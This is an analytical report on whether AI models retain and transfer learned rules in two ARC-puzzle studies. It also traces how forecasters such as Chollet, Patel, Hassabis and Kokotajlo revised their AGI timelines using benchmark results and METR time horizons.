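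Patel complains mainly that models don't keep what they learn, and Sutskever mainly that they don't transfer it. Two studies from late 2026 come close to testing these abilities separately. *Continual-ARC*, by Lenton and colleagues, tests whether systems keep the rules they learn and whether that learning helps with new ones. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tests whether models can use a single rule in several ways.

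### Old rules and new rules

The main stream in Continual-ARC has 200 puzzles, eight for each of 25 rules from the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. A rule tends to appear a few times in quick succession and then not appear again for a while, in one case for 141 puzzles. Every puzzle has a label identifying its rule, so the system doesn't have to recognise a rule it has seen before.

A system uses one point for each worked example and each wrong answer, with a limit of eight of each per puzzle. Failing the puzzle counts as using all 16 points. A system that solves a puzzle after two examples and one wrong answer has used 3 of its 16 points, or 19%.

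After the stream, the researchers froze each system and gave it two 100-puzzle tests. One used new grids for the 25 old rules to measure how well the system had retained them. The other measured transfer to 100 rules that had not appeared in the stream. Transfer should be possible because Hodel's library of 160 functions supplies the parts for all the old rules and at least some of the new ones.

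The table shows how much each system saved compared with its own run with the memory wiped. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| System | Saved on old rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B with its own notes | −1% (−4 to 3) | −1% (−5 to 3) |
| Qwen with stored worked examples | 37% (26 to 51) | −1% (−5 to 3) |
| Qwen with one stored program per rule | 65% (46 to 86) | 3% (−2 to 9) |
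| Qwen with all of GLM's files in its context | 64% (55 to 72) | 2% (−3 to 7) |
| Qwen with trained weights | 57% (48 to 67) | 29% (23 to 35) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash with its own notes, three runs | 25% (17 to 33) | 8% (3 to 12) |
| GLM told to store one program per rule | 74% (64 to 84) | 7% (−2 to 16) |

The fourth row is the clearest evidence in either study that a system can keep old rules without transferring anything to new ones. GLM, the stronger model, had played the whole stream under expert instructions and saved its programs and worked examples. The researchers put all 71 files, about 89,000 tokens, into Qwen's context, so Qwen did not have to search for the right file and risk missing it. With the files, Qwen handled the old rules about as well as it did after training, but it was no better at new ones.

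In the main comparison, no method that kept notes or programs in a harness produced a measurable saving on new rules. GLM's 8% saving came from further runs, so notes may transfer a little. A different model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, showed the same pattern on a stream of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. With one stored program per rule, it saved 92% on old rules and nothing measurable on new ones.

### Filing problems

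GLM's own notes helped so little with the old rules mainly because the harness rarely showed GLM those notes. GLM had written down a rule for each of the 25 tasks, but at the start of each puzzle the harness listed at most six notes, which it chose before the model had received the puzzle. In the run the researchers examined, a rule with a note came back 154 times, and the list included its note only 40 times. GLM spent 10.6% of its budget on those 40 puzzles and 23.7% on the other 114.

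Three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, each failed at a different step. One kept nothing beyond the current session, another stored mostly general advice, and the third never retrieved an earlier answer. The model could use a good record but needed to be told what a good record was. When the researchers told it to write a program for each rule, check it, store it and run it next time, all three harnesses saved between 62% and 72% on old rules at high reasoning effort.

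Poor organization does not explain the lack of transfer, which persisted when the researchers asked GLM to build a library of small functions that different rules could share. The library ended up with 75 functions, and all 25 of GLM's programs used it. But 21 of those programs simply called a function containing the whole solution to one task, and only one function served two programs.

They then gave GLM the parts of the old rules as 131 ready-made functions. It used them in fewer than one in ten attempts and saved nothing measurable. Ready-made skills can help elsewhere. *SkillNet* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 40% higher average rewards in simulated text environments, although agents were still weak at finding and combining skills.

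GLM's result is less damning than it looks, because it already solved about 96% of the new puzzles when it followed the expert instructions with no memory, which left little room to improve. Most of its remaining cost came from buying examples, which any solver needs to identify an unfamiliar rule. Qwen's lack of improvement is more informative because it failed most of the new puzzles and had more room to improve.

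### Training on a stronger model's moves

Only training Qwen's weights clearly helped with new rules. The researchers used DAgger, in which a student model plays and a stronger teacher model provides the reply it would have given in each situation the student reaches. Training then makes the student more likely to reply as the teacher did. Because the situations come from the student's own play, the student also learns what to do after its own mistakes. GLM, the teacher, supplied about 21,000 replies.

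The trained Qwen saved 29% on new rules, about half of what it saved on old ones. It did not measurably forget the rules it had gone longest without practising, which is unsurprising because every round of training replayed all the earlier games. The intervals in the table do not account for variation between training runs, but a second model trained from scratch on the same replies did about as well.

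More practice helped further. A version of Qwen trained on 50 rules saved 40% on new ones, and a version trained on 100 saved 39%. Training the 100-rule version more thoroughly on the same data raised its saving to 46%. Training on more rules also meant more practice overall, so it is unclear whether the variety or the amount of practice mattered more.

The two students learned from very different material, so their results don't establish that weights transfer knowledge and notes do not. GLM's replies came to 21.3 million tokens and included its reasoning about each move, while the files were mostly finished solutions and less than a two-hundredth as long. Finished solutions are likely to teach less about solving problems than explanations of each step.

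The researchers also tried giving Qwen general advice. They asked GLM to write a letter containing whatever would most help Qwen with future puzzles, including new kinds, and kept it in Qwen's context throughout. With the letter, Qwen did slightly worse on new rules than it had without any memory. But the letter was under 1,800 tokens, so the lessons being compared were still unequal. Context alone could not hold an equal lesson, because GLM's replies would fill Qwen's context window 162 times. This is a practical reason to train the weights, whatever explains the difference in transfer.

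### Learning the puzzles or learning the software

Part of what Qwen learned was how to use the harness rather than how to solve puzzles. Before training, it solved 31 of the 100 new puzzles in a simpler loop with no memory or coding tools, but only 18 in the harness. About two thirds of its test puzzles in the harness ended because it failed to state its next action in a form that the software could read. After training, it solved 47 to 52 in the harness. Of the roughly 31 extra puzzles, 13 only brought it level with its earlier score in the simpler loop.

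Training also stopped the model from answering before it had seen any examples, which the untrained model did on 35% of the new puzzles. Giving the untrained model the page of playing advice that GLM had read while teaching saved 9% on new rules, and training saved another 19 percentage points.

Lenton and colleagues conclude that Qwen also learned "something fundamental about ARC itself", but most of trained Qwen's lead over the simple loop could come from finally learning to use the harness's coding tools. GLM, which had no trouble with the harness, solved about 94 of the new puzzles there without any memory, compared with 78 in the simple loop. The harness therefore added about 16 puzzles for a model that could use it, and trained Qwen's lead was about 18. Running the trained weights in the simple loop would show how much of the improvement remains without the tools.

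Either way, Qwen improved on rules it had not practised, so something transferred. If Ben learns to use the firm's claims software properly, he will handle every kind of claim better, even kinds he has never seen. That is valuable, but it differs from getting better at working out unfamiliar rules.

### Five uses of one rule

PotARCin starts from puzzles that models can mostly solve. Beger and colleagues borrowed the idea of "Potemkin understanding" from Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, who use the term for cases where a model correctly answers the standard question about a concept but fails related questions that a person who understood the concept would get right.

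For the puzzle with pink rectangles, the standard test asks only for one finished grid, with green borders and yellow holes. PotARCin would ask a model to do five other things with the same rule:

- write a program that applies it to any suitable grid (definition);
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it (classification);
- invent a new pair that follows it (generation);
- repair a pair that contains a mistake (editing);
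- start from a finished grid and produce one that it could have come from (inversion).

Scoring is automatic. A model passes the definition task only if its program is right on roughly 300 grids, and passes the classification task only if all five of its judgements are right. The table gives the results on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, with two runs per model.

| Model | Standard | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | All five |
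|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 79% | 76% | 88% | 86% | 88% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 74% | 84% | 77% | 84% | 85% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 65% | 64% | 72% | 80% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 67% | 72% | 79% | 88% | 91% | 38% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 57% | 42% | 65% | 69% | 77% | 21% |

The last column makes the models look worse than they are. A model that gets each of five questions right 85% of the time, with independent errors, will get all five right only 44% of the time. Every model got all five right more often than its separate scores would predict if errors were independent. GPT-5.4, for instance, did so on 47% of puzzles, compared with a predicted 34%.

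The gap between scores on the standard test and on definition is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 filled in the correct grid 88% of the time but wrote a correct program only 67% of the time, so in at least 21% of cases it got the right answer but could not write a rule that worked in general. Bad programming was seldom the reason, since 84% of the failed programs across the five models ran but gave a wrong grid. Kimi K2.5 is an exception, as it wrote correct programs about as often as it filled in correct grids.

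### Unreliable or inconsistent?

Each question in PotARCin begins in a new context, with the puzzle's examples shown again, so the model has to work out the rule again for each question. The study doesn't test whether the model keeps the rule. Beger and colleagues use the term "skill acquisition" for what they measure, but say they mean learning within a task. A model that fails one of the five questions may be unable to use the rule in the way that question requires, or it may have missed the rule on that attempt.

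The researchers tried to separate these explanations using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five questions. GPT-5.4 failed at least once 25.5% of the time when asked all five once more, and 20.2% of the time when asked the same kind of question five times. So most of the failures on these puzzles look like ordinary unreliability, and varying the question adds about five percentage points. When the researchers drew ten new sets of questions for each puzzle, GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

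Its programs were much more dependable. The researchers ran those it had already written on up to 10,000 more grids, and none that had passed later failed. Stored programs also worked best on old rules in Continual-ARC. A model that works out a rule correctly and saves it as a program does not need to work it out again.

In Beger and colleagues' counts, models that had written a correct program still got 7% of individual classifications wrong, along with 16% of generated pairs and 10% of inversions. These error rates are more informative than the result they put more weight on. When a model had written a correct program but got another question wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly stated, but a correct program is bound to disagree with most wrong answers.

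The corresponding error rates were 19%, 40% and 30% on 50 new puzzles the researchers designed, though these come from only 128 correct programs. The models did much worse on the new puzzles overall, scoring 17% to 64% on the standard test and 1% to 8% on all five questions. That may be because they had practised on the public puzzles, but the researchers also think the new ones are harder than ARC-AGI-1, which could explain some of the drop.

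Some apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous puzzle, because two or three examples can fit several rules and PotARCin accepts only one. The wrong pairs that models most often accepted as valid were generally based on human mistakes, which may follow another rule that fits the examples. The study also has no human scores on the five questions. Since people averaged only about 60% on a single attempt at the standard version, many would presumably fail at least one of the five.

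Most of the models also ran below their best because they used low reasoning effort. Claude's score on all five questions fell from 38% to 22% when the researchers removed its thinking budget, which suggests that more thinking could raise the other models' scores too. All five models are now well behind the frontier. PotARCin supports the claim that a model can answer correctly without having a reusable rule, but it doesn't show how common this is in the models of late 2026.

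### A test for a frontier model

Both papers are recent preprints about small coloured grids, and the trained model in Continual-ARC is very small by current standards. The obvious next step is to repeat the comparison with a frontier model, but the existing puzzles are too easy for that, because a model that can already solve nearly every new puzzle has almost nothing to gain from transfer. Given three examples, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 98.5% of the puzzles that Lenton and colleagues drew from their main stream and its test of new rules. It also solved 91% of their ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and all 100 levels it played in their version of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

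A decisive experiment would need rules that share parts but that the model usually fails to find at first. Researchers could give three copies of the model the same stream of problems. They would wipe the first copy's memory, let the second keep notes, and train the third's weights on the same experience. They would then test all three on old rules, new rules and PotARCin's five questions, using a harness the model already handles well.

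DAgger would help little here, because a frontier model has no stronger teacher. The third copy would have to learn from its own attempts. When the researchers trained Qwen on the games it had won, its progress stalled after a few early wins. Only the developer of a closed model could do this training.

If the second and third copies both improved on new rules, the failure of notes in Continual-ARC would look like a weakness of smaller models, and better notes might be enough. If only the third improved, fixed weights would be an obstacle, as Patel suspected. If both kept the old rules but neither got better at new ones, solving the memory problem would not help with Sutskever's problem.

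## How forecasters changed their dates

Until someone runs an experiment like that on a frontier model, forecasters have to rely on benchmark scores, product releases and their own experience. Two careful forecasters can see the same result and change their dates by very different amounts, depending on what each thinks current models lack.

Here is an invented example. Erin gives a 20% chance to AGI by 2030. Then a benchmark saturates, which means that the best models get nearly full marks and it can no longer tell them apart. Erin believes the benchmark tests the very ability that models lack. She had thought saturation was 60% likely if AGI is coming by 2030 and only 20% likely if it isn't. Her new probability is

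(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 43%

Farid also starts at 20%, but he thinks the bottleneck is continual learning, which the benchmark doesn't require. He had thought saturation was 60% likely if AGI is coming by 2030 and 50% likely otherwise, so his new probability is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 23%

Erin more than doubles her forecast and Farid hardly changes his, but neither has made a mistake. Their responses differ because they disagreed beforehand about what they could learn from the benchmark.

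The same numbers say what each should do if the benchmark does not saturate. Erin drops to 11% and Farid to 17%. Anyone who would treat a high score as strong evidence for early AGI has to treat a low score as evidence against it, and the reverse. The Effective Altruism Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cites the weak scores that models then had on ARC-AGI-2. A reader whom those scores persuaded should have moved a good way back when GPT-6 Astra reached 95%. (The post also cites everyday reasoning errors and slow progress from one model to the next, which the puzzle scores don't address.)

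Erin's forecast should rise less if the model may have practised on similar tasks. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the developer trained it on thousands of imitations of the benchmark. If AGI is far away, saturation would be 50% likely with that training and 20% likely without it, which averages to 35%. Her forecast then rises to 30% instead of 43%.

### Chollet's dates

Chollet is closer to Erin, since he designed the ARC tests to measure what he thinks models lack. In 2024 he told Patel that methods based only on scaling language models had reached a plateau. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* reports that he doubted they would solve his puzzles, though he called the question empirical. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, Voss (2026) recalls him saying that same year that the industry's emphasis on language models had delayed AGI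 by five to ten years.

By August 2025 Chollet had cut his own estimate from about ten years to about five, mainly because of the arrival of reasoning models such as o3, which he credited with recombination. The abstract of a talk he gave later that year, Chollet (2025), *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, still states that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". His shorter forecast fits his view of the bottleneck, since he was responding to developers' adoption of a different method. In The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, and by that definition o3 had shown a small amount of intelligence.

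In March 2026 he gave 2030 or the early 2030s. His August 2025 estimate of five years meant August 2030, so he had kept the same date or moved it slightly later.

The next change came with Astra. That February he had predicted that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. After Astra's near-perfect run, he wrote that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and would surprise a lot of people. Commenters quoted both statements in a Hacker News thread opened by the user intenex. He also brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of a report by The Decoder. The summary doesn't give the new forecast year. Astra's result came about six months earlier than he had predicted, but that doesn't mean he halved his estimate of the time left until AGI.

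Chollet had said in advance that he would treat such a result as important. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when the benchmark came out, he told Fast Company that AI would really be getting closer to AGI if scores rose quickly. A participant in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* expected him to say instead that the companies had gamed the test, and then to release a fourth version. ARC Prize does plan a new version, but Chollet took the result seriously and changed his date.

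However, he had qualified his forecast for the benchmark in February, writing that "numbers will go up fast" if the big companies targeted ARC-AGI-3 directly, as he thought they had done with ARC-AGI-2. He therefore expected a fast rise from either direct targeting or progress towards AGI. Since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra practised on similar games, he is in the same position as Erin after she allows for practice, and a moderate change of date is easier to defend than a large one.

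Chollet has clearly shortened his forecast twice, which raises another problem. A forecaster who expects the next benchmark to be solved early, and expects to shorten the forecast when that happens, already has reason to shorten it. Two changes in the same direction are too few to show that Chollet makes the error of waiting. A third, after the next ARC benchmark, would be harder to explain as a response to unexpected results.

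### Patel's dates and Hassabis's

In his June 2025 essay, Patel gave the years by which he would accept an even bet that AI would have each of two abilities. He chose 2028 for an AI that could do his small company's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including collecting receipts from various websites, emailing people for missing invoices and filing the return. He chose 2032 for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person does, in any white-collar work.

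He had separate reasons for the two dates. For the taxes, he thought computer use was at about the stage language had reached with GPT-2, an early and unreliable model from 2019. Developers had far less data on people using software than on people writing. An agent might also work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which slows training. He thought continual learning was harder because he saw no obvious way to add it to existing models. But seven years is a long time in this field, and OpenAI had only just released the first GPT seven years before his essay.

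Patel's dates were midpoints of a very wide distribution. He summed up his view as "this decade or bust", though by "bust" he meant only a lower chance in each later year. Developers had been increasing the computing power used for training about fourfold a year, and he didn't think they could afford to continue past 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms.

In November 2026 he forecast superintelligence by 2030. This is a different event, so the forecast does not formally replace either date. But a superintelligence could presumably learn a job, so the new forecast implies that 2032 is at least two years too late. He moved the date although he still thinks that models learn poorly at work. In terms of the worked example, he used to give little weight to evidence about automated research and now gives it a lot.

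That evidence is disputed. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examine its internal data. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR found Anthropic's index of model capability rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that research done with AI help probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and leave open how much came from AI. If they are right, the acceleration could end when the funding runs out.

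Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, lists much the same missing abilities as Patel did in 2025 but gives a much earlier date for AGI. In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as problems that researchers still had to solve. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could still be five to ten years away. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or a little sooner, and by October he was saying 2028 or 2029.

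A forecaster who has identified a bottleneck still needs to estimate how long it will take to remove before predicting a date. Hassabis evidently expects this to be quick, partly because of the progress of agents that carry out tasks in many steps. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates with some care.

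### Greenblatt after GPT-5

Greenblatt moved his forecast the other way in August 2025, without deciding that models had a fundamental flaw. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he explained that he had earlier seen a real chance of very fast progress that year because developers were greatly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning and several were completing training runs much larger than GPT-4's. If this had gone as well as it might have, a model could by then have completed half of the METR software tasks that take people eight hours.

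GPT-5 fell well short of that. METR's later *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts its time horizon at 214 minutes, or about three and a half hours. Greenblatt thought progress in 2025 had probably been somewhat faster than the long-run trend, but without a large jump despite the larger training runs. He therefore thought the shortest timelines had become less likely.

Erin would have made this calculation if her benchmark had not saturated. Greenblatt lengthened his forecast after GPT-5, which some readers found odd because the model was better than its predecessors. But his earlier forecast had already assumed some improvement and allowed for a larger one than GPT-5 delivered.

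### METR's time horizon

The measure he used has become the most common evidence in arguments about dates. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete each one. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. In slightly simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, k is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The model's own working time doesn't matter. A model with a horizon of two hours may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

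Forecasters sometimes prefer the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon, and is a quarter of it if k is 1. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, roughly fits this ratio, with an 80% horizon of about four hours and a 50% horizon of at least sixteen.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Several groups later estimated a doubling time of around four months.

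METR warns that its figures above sixteen hours are unreliable. Few of its current tasks take people that long, so a model's results on a handful of them can change its horizon a lot. This is why Mythos Preview has only a lower bound. METR's chart therefore cannot show whether progress was above or below the trend in the second half of 2026, the period forecasters most wanted to know about.

Some have used another measure to estimate time horizons longer than METR can measure well. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI finds that the best score has been rising by 14 or 15 points a year, which would mean that the horizon doubles about every four months. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers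 organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate assumes that the relationship between the two measures still holds for such long tasks.

### Moving later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project relied on METR's measure for its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI research speeds up once models can take over programming, and superintelligence follows soon after. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI at the time was 2028. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, because events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

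In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that horizons were now doubling every four to four and a half months. Naam wrote in November that the latest updates from the project's leaders still pointed to a takeoff fairly soon.

Press reports have made these changes hard to follow. Voss reported in October 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed AGI back from 2027 to 2034. Voss dated the change to January, three months before the authors moved their dates earlier. The year 2034 is also hard to reconcile with what Kokotajlo had said two months earlier, and it may refer to a different milestone, such as superintelligence.

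A small change in the doubling time can cause swings of this size. Starting from sixteen hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, after seven doublings. That would happen in late 2027 if the horizon doubled every 89 days, in mid-2028 if it doubled every four months, and at the end of 2029 if it doubled every 196 days. All three rates come from published analyses of the same trend. Kokotajlo and his colleagues could therefore have moved their dates by a year or two in each direction without changing their minds about what models lack.

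### Whether a straight line assumes there is no bottleneck

The software developer who writes as Egg Syntax objected to this kind of forecast in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024). He was replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had argued that straight lines on graphs pointed to AGI within a few years. Egg Syntax cited studies in which language models failed badly at planning, scheduling and new visual puzzles, including Chollet's. He asked whether the failure was real and, if so, whether larger models or the tools and software around them could overcome it. If neither could, the lines on the graphs could continue for years without leading to AGI.

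One of the planning tests, Blocksworld, shows what he was worried about. A solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. A second version has the same logic but replaces the usual words with meaningless ones. A model that could plan should do about as well on both, but the models of early 2024 solved many of the ordinary problems and hardly any of the reworded ones.

Five months later, he changed his mind in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*. OpenAI had released o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. He had described in his first essay what kind of result to look for, and this was one. He concluded that language models were more likely to be capable of general reasoning, that they might lead to AGI without a breakthrough, and that his timelines should be shorter.

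In a survey of 475 AI researchers, published in March 2025 and cited by Voss, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a current approach. A respondent who considered reasoning models a new approach could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI by 2030.

The ability in doubt may have changed, but the argument still holds and now applies best to continual learning. METR's tasks are self-contained, and it times skilled programmers who are usually new to the project. Naam notes that someone who knows the code well may be up to ten times as fast. A model with a ten-hour horizon might therefore complete only what an experienced member of staff could do in an hour. This method leaves out the advantage that Ben gained over his first six months at the insurance firm.

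Anna's case shows how the line could mislead. Suppose she gets better at her job every year and can settle larger claims in a single day. A chart of the largest claim she can settle would rise steadily, and someone could extend it to claims that take a month. But she forgets everything overnight, which the chart doesn't show, so she would fail the first of those claims on the second morning.

Extrapolation can allow for bottlenecks, though. Models have overcome several since 2019, including the weakness at planning, and the trend includes the time that this took. Defenders of extrapolation can assume that models will keep overcoming the difficulties of longer tasks at the same rate. That is reasonable for difficulties that grow gradually with the length of a task, such as the chance of making a mistake and failing to notice it, but much riskier for an ability that short tasks don't use at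 all.

Whether continual learning is of the second kind depends on how well notes can replace it. If Anna's diary is good enough, she can finish the month-long claim, and the trend continues. The effect of poor notes should appear first on tasks that take people several weeks. A model that relied on such notes would fall further and further below the trend on those tasks, even as its results on one-day tasks kept improving.

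### Figures from real work

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at tasks that their own researchers give them, and the results are far below the trend. On Naam's analysis, Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes, and OpenAI's do so on tasks of about sixteen minutes. Estimates based on METR's scale and the Epoch index were 41 and 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

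If the tenfold difference between newcomers and experts applied in full, it would reduce the discrepancy at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam acknowledges that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had warned that real work might lag well behind benchmark tasks. Even a 100-fold discrepancy would delay their forecast by only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. Slow growth is a more serious problem for the forecast than a low starting point, because the delay would get longer every month.

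An 80% horizon is hard to measure reliably in an office. A model with a 50% horizon of sixteen hours and k equal to 1 has an 80% horizon of four hours. If 15% of its tasks fail whatever their length, because the instructions are vague or a tool is broken, the 80% horizon drops to one hour. If 19% fail, it drops to twelve minutes, although the 50% horizon is still about ten hours. With 20% or more, no task is short enough for the model to succeed 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that an 80% horizon of a few minutes can come from a small share of impossible tasks as well as from a weak model.

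To account for this problem, Naam raised OpenAI's figure to sixteen minutes, allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. He maintains that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. The same problem could also make growth look slower than it is, because researchers tend to give a better model vaguer and more ambitious work. If this raised the share of hopeless tasks from 15% to 19% over the summer, the 80% horizon would have shrunk fivefold with no change in the model. A chart of the 50% horizon for the same work would be a better guide, because a few extra failures barely affect it.

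His figures do strengthen Farid's side of the argument. Sceptics could previously say only that benchmarks leave out the messy parts of work, but his measurements show that agents do much worse when those parts are included. Like OpenAI's count of human interventions, the measurements are evidence of a bottleneck but don't show what it is.

### A panel and a crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey in which the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both are more than ten years later than the dates Chollet, Patel and Hassabis give.

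The wording of the question explains much of the difference. AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one profession that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. Most of the panel also has to agree that AGI exists. The dates assume that this happens before 2100, which the experts consider 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, though only very roughly, because medians from a group don't combine exactly. Without the assumption, the median would be later.

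Even so, the institute observes in another 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But someone who believes in a bottleneck that benchmarks don't measure could raise their benchmark forecasts and, like Farid, leave their AGI date nearly unchanged.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, users' median date for the first general AI system was 2031 at the end of 2024, according to Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). By late July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032, even though the best models had gone from failing almost every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle to solving nine in ten over the same period.

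Some of the delay may come simply from time passing without AGI. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster is certain AGI will arrive within ten years and thinks all dates in that period are equally likely. The median is the start of 2030. If two years pass without AGI, the remaining dates run from the start of 2027 to the end of 2034, and the median moves a year later, to the start of 2031, even though the forecaster has learned nothing else. The median would stay at the start of 2030 only if the forecaster also saw evidence that AGI would come sooner.

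Forecasts also depend on how general AI is defined. To count on Metaculus, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on a wide range of exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its parts. Results on the grid puzzles aren't evidence that a system can assemble the car, so a forecaster who thinks robotics will be the last obstacle would have no reason to change their date even if every benchmark in this report saturated. The median can also move without anyone changing their mind, because different people forecast at different times.

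Metaculus has another question, about "weakly general" AI, that has no car requirement. In July 2026 its median forecast was August 2028, about four years earlier than the other question's median. Its requirements include learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play, so it tests learning speed in a small way.

### The forecasts side by side

The table gives each forecast in the forecaster's own terms. A dash means the forecaster gave no earlier date for that event, or no particular new evidence.

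| Who | Date stated | Event | Old date | New date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | August 2025 | AGI | about 10 years away | about 5 years away | probably reasoning models such as o3 |
| Chollet | March 2026 | AGI | about 2030 | 2030 or early 2030s | – |
| Chollet | September 2026 | AGI | 2030 or early 2030s | earlier, year not reported | ARC-AGI-3 saturated in half the time he expected |
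| Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small company's taxes from start to finish | – | 2028 | slow progress in computer use |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as people do | – | 2032 | no clear route to continual learning |
| Patel | November 2026 | superintelligence | – | by 2030 | progress in mathematics and automated AI research |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 3 to 5 years away | 2028 or 2029 | progress of autonomous agents |
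| Greenblatt | August 2025 | AGI | some chance of a very early date | a smaller chance | no jump in 2025 despite larger training runs |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | AGI | 2028 | around 2030 | events slower than in *AI 2027* |
| AI Futures | April 2026 | stages from automated coding to superintelligence | later | earlier | horizons doubling every 4 to 4.5 months |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | better than top professionals at all non-physical work | – | 2050, if before 2100 | – |
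| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | same | – | 2047, if before 2100 | – |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | general AI, including robotics | 2031 | October 2032 | – |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | weakly general AI | – | August 2028 | – |

Several of these forecasts could come true together. A system might do Patel's taxes in 2028 and meet Hassabis's standard in 2029. If it still could not assemble the model car until 2032, the Metaculus forecast would also be right, and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's condition, which covers every profession, could still be unmet. Patel's two forecasts from June 2025 are the easiest to check, because he described what the system would have to do for him.
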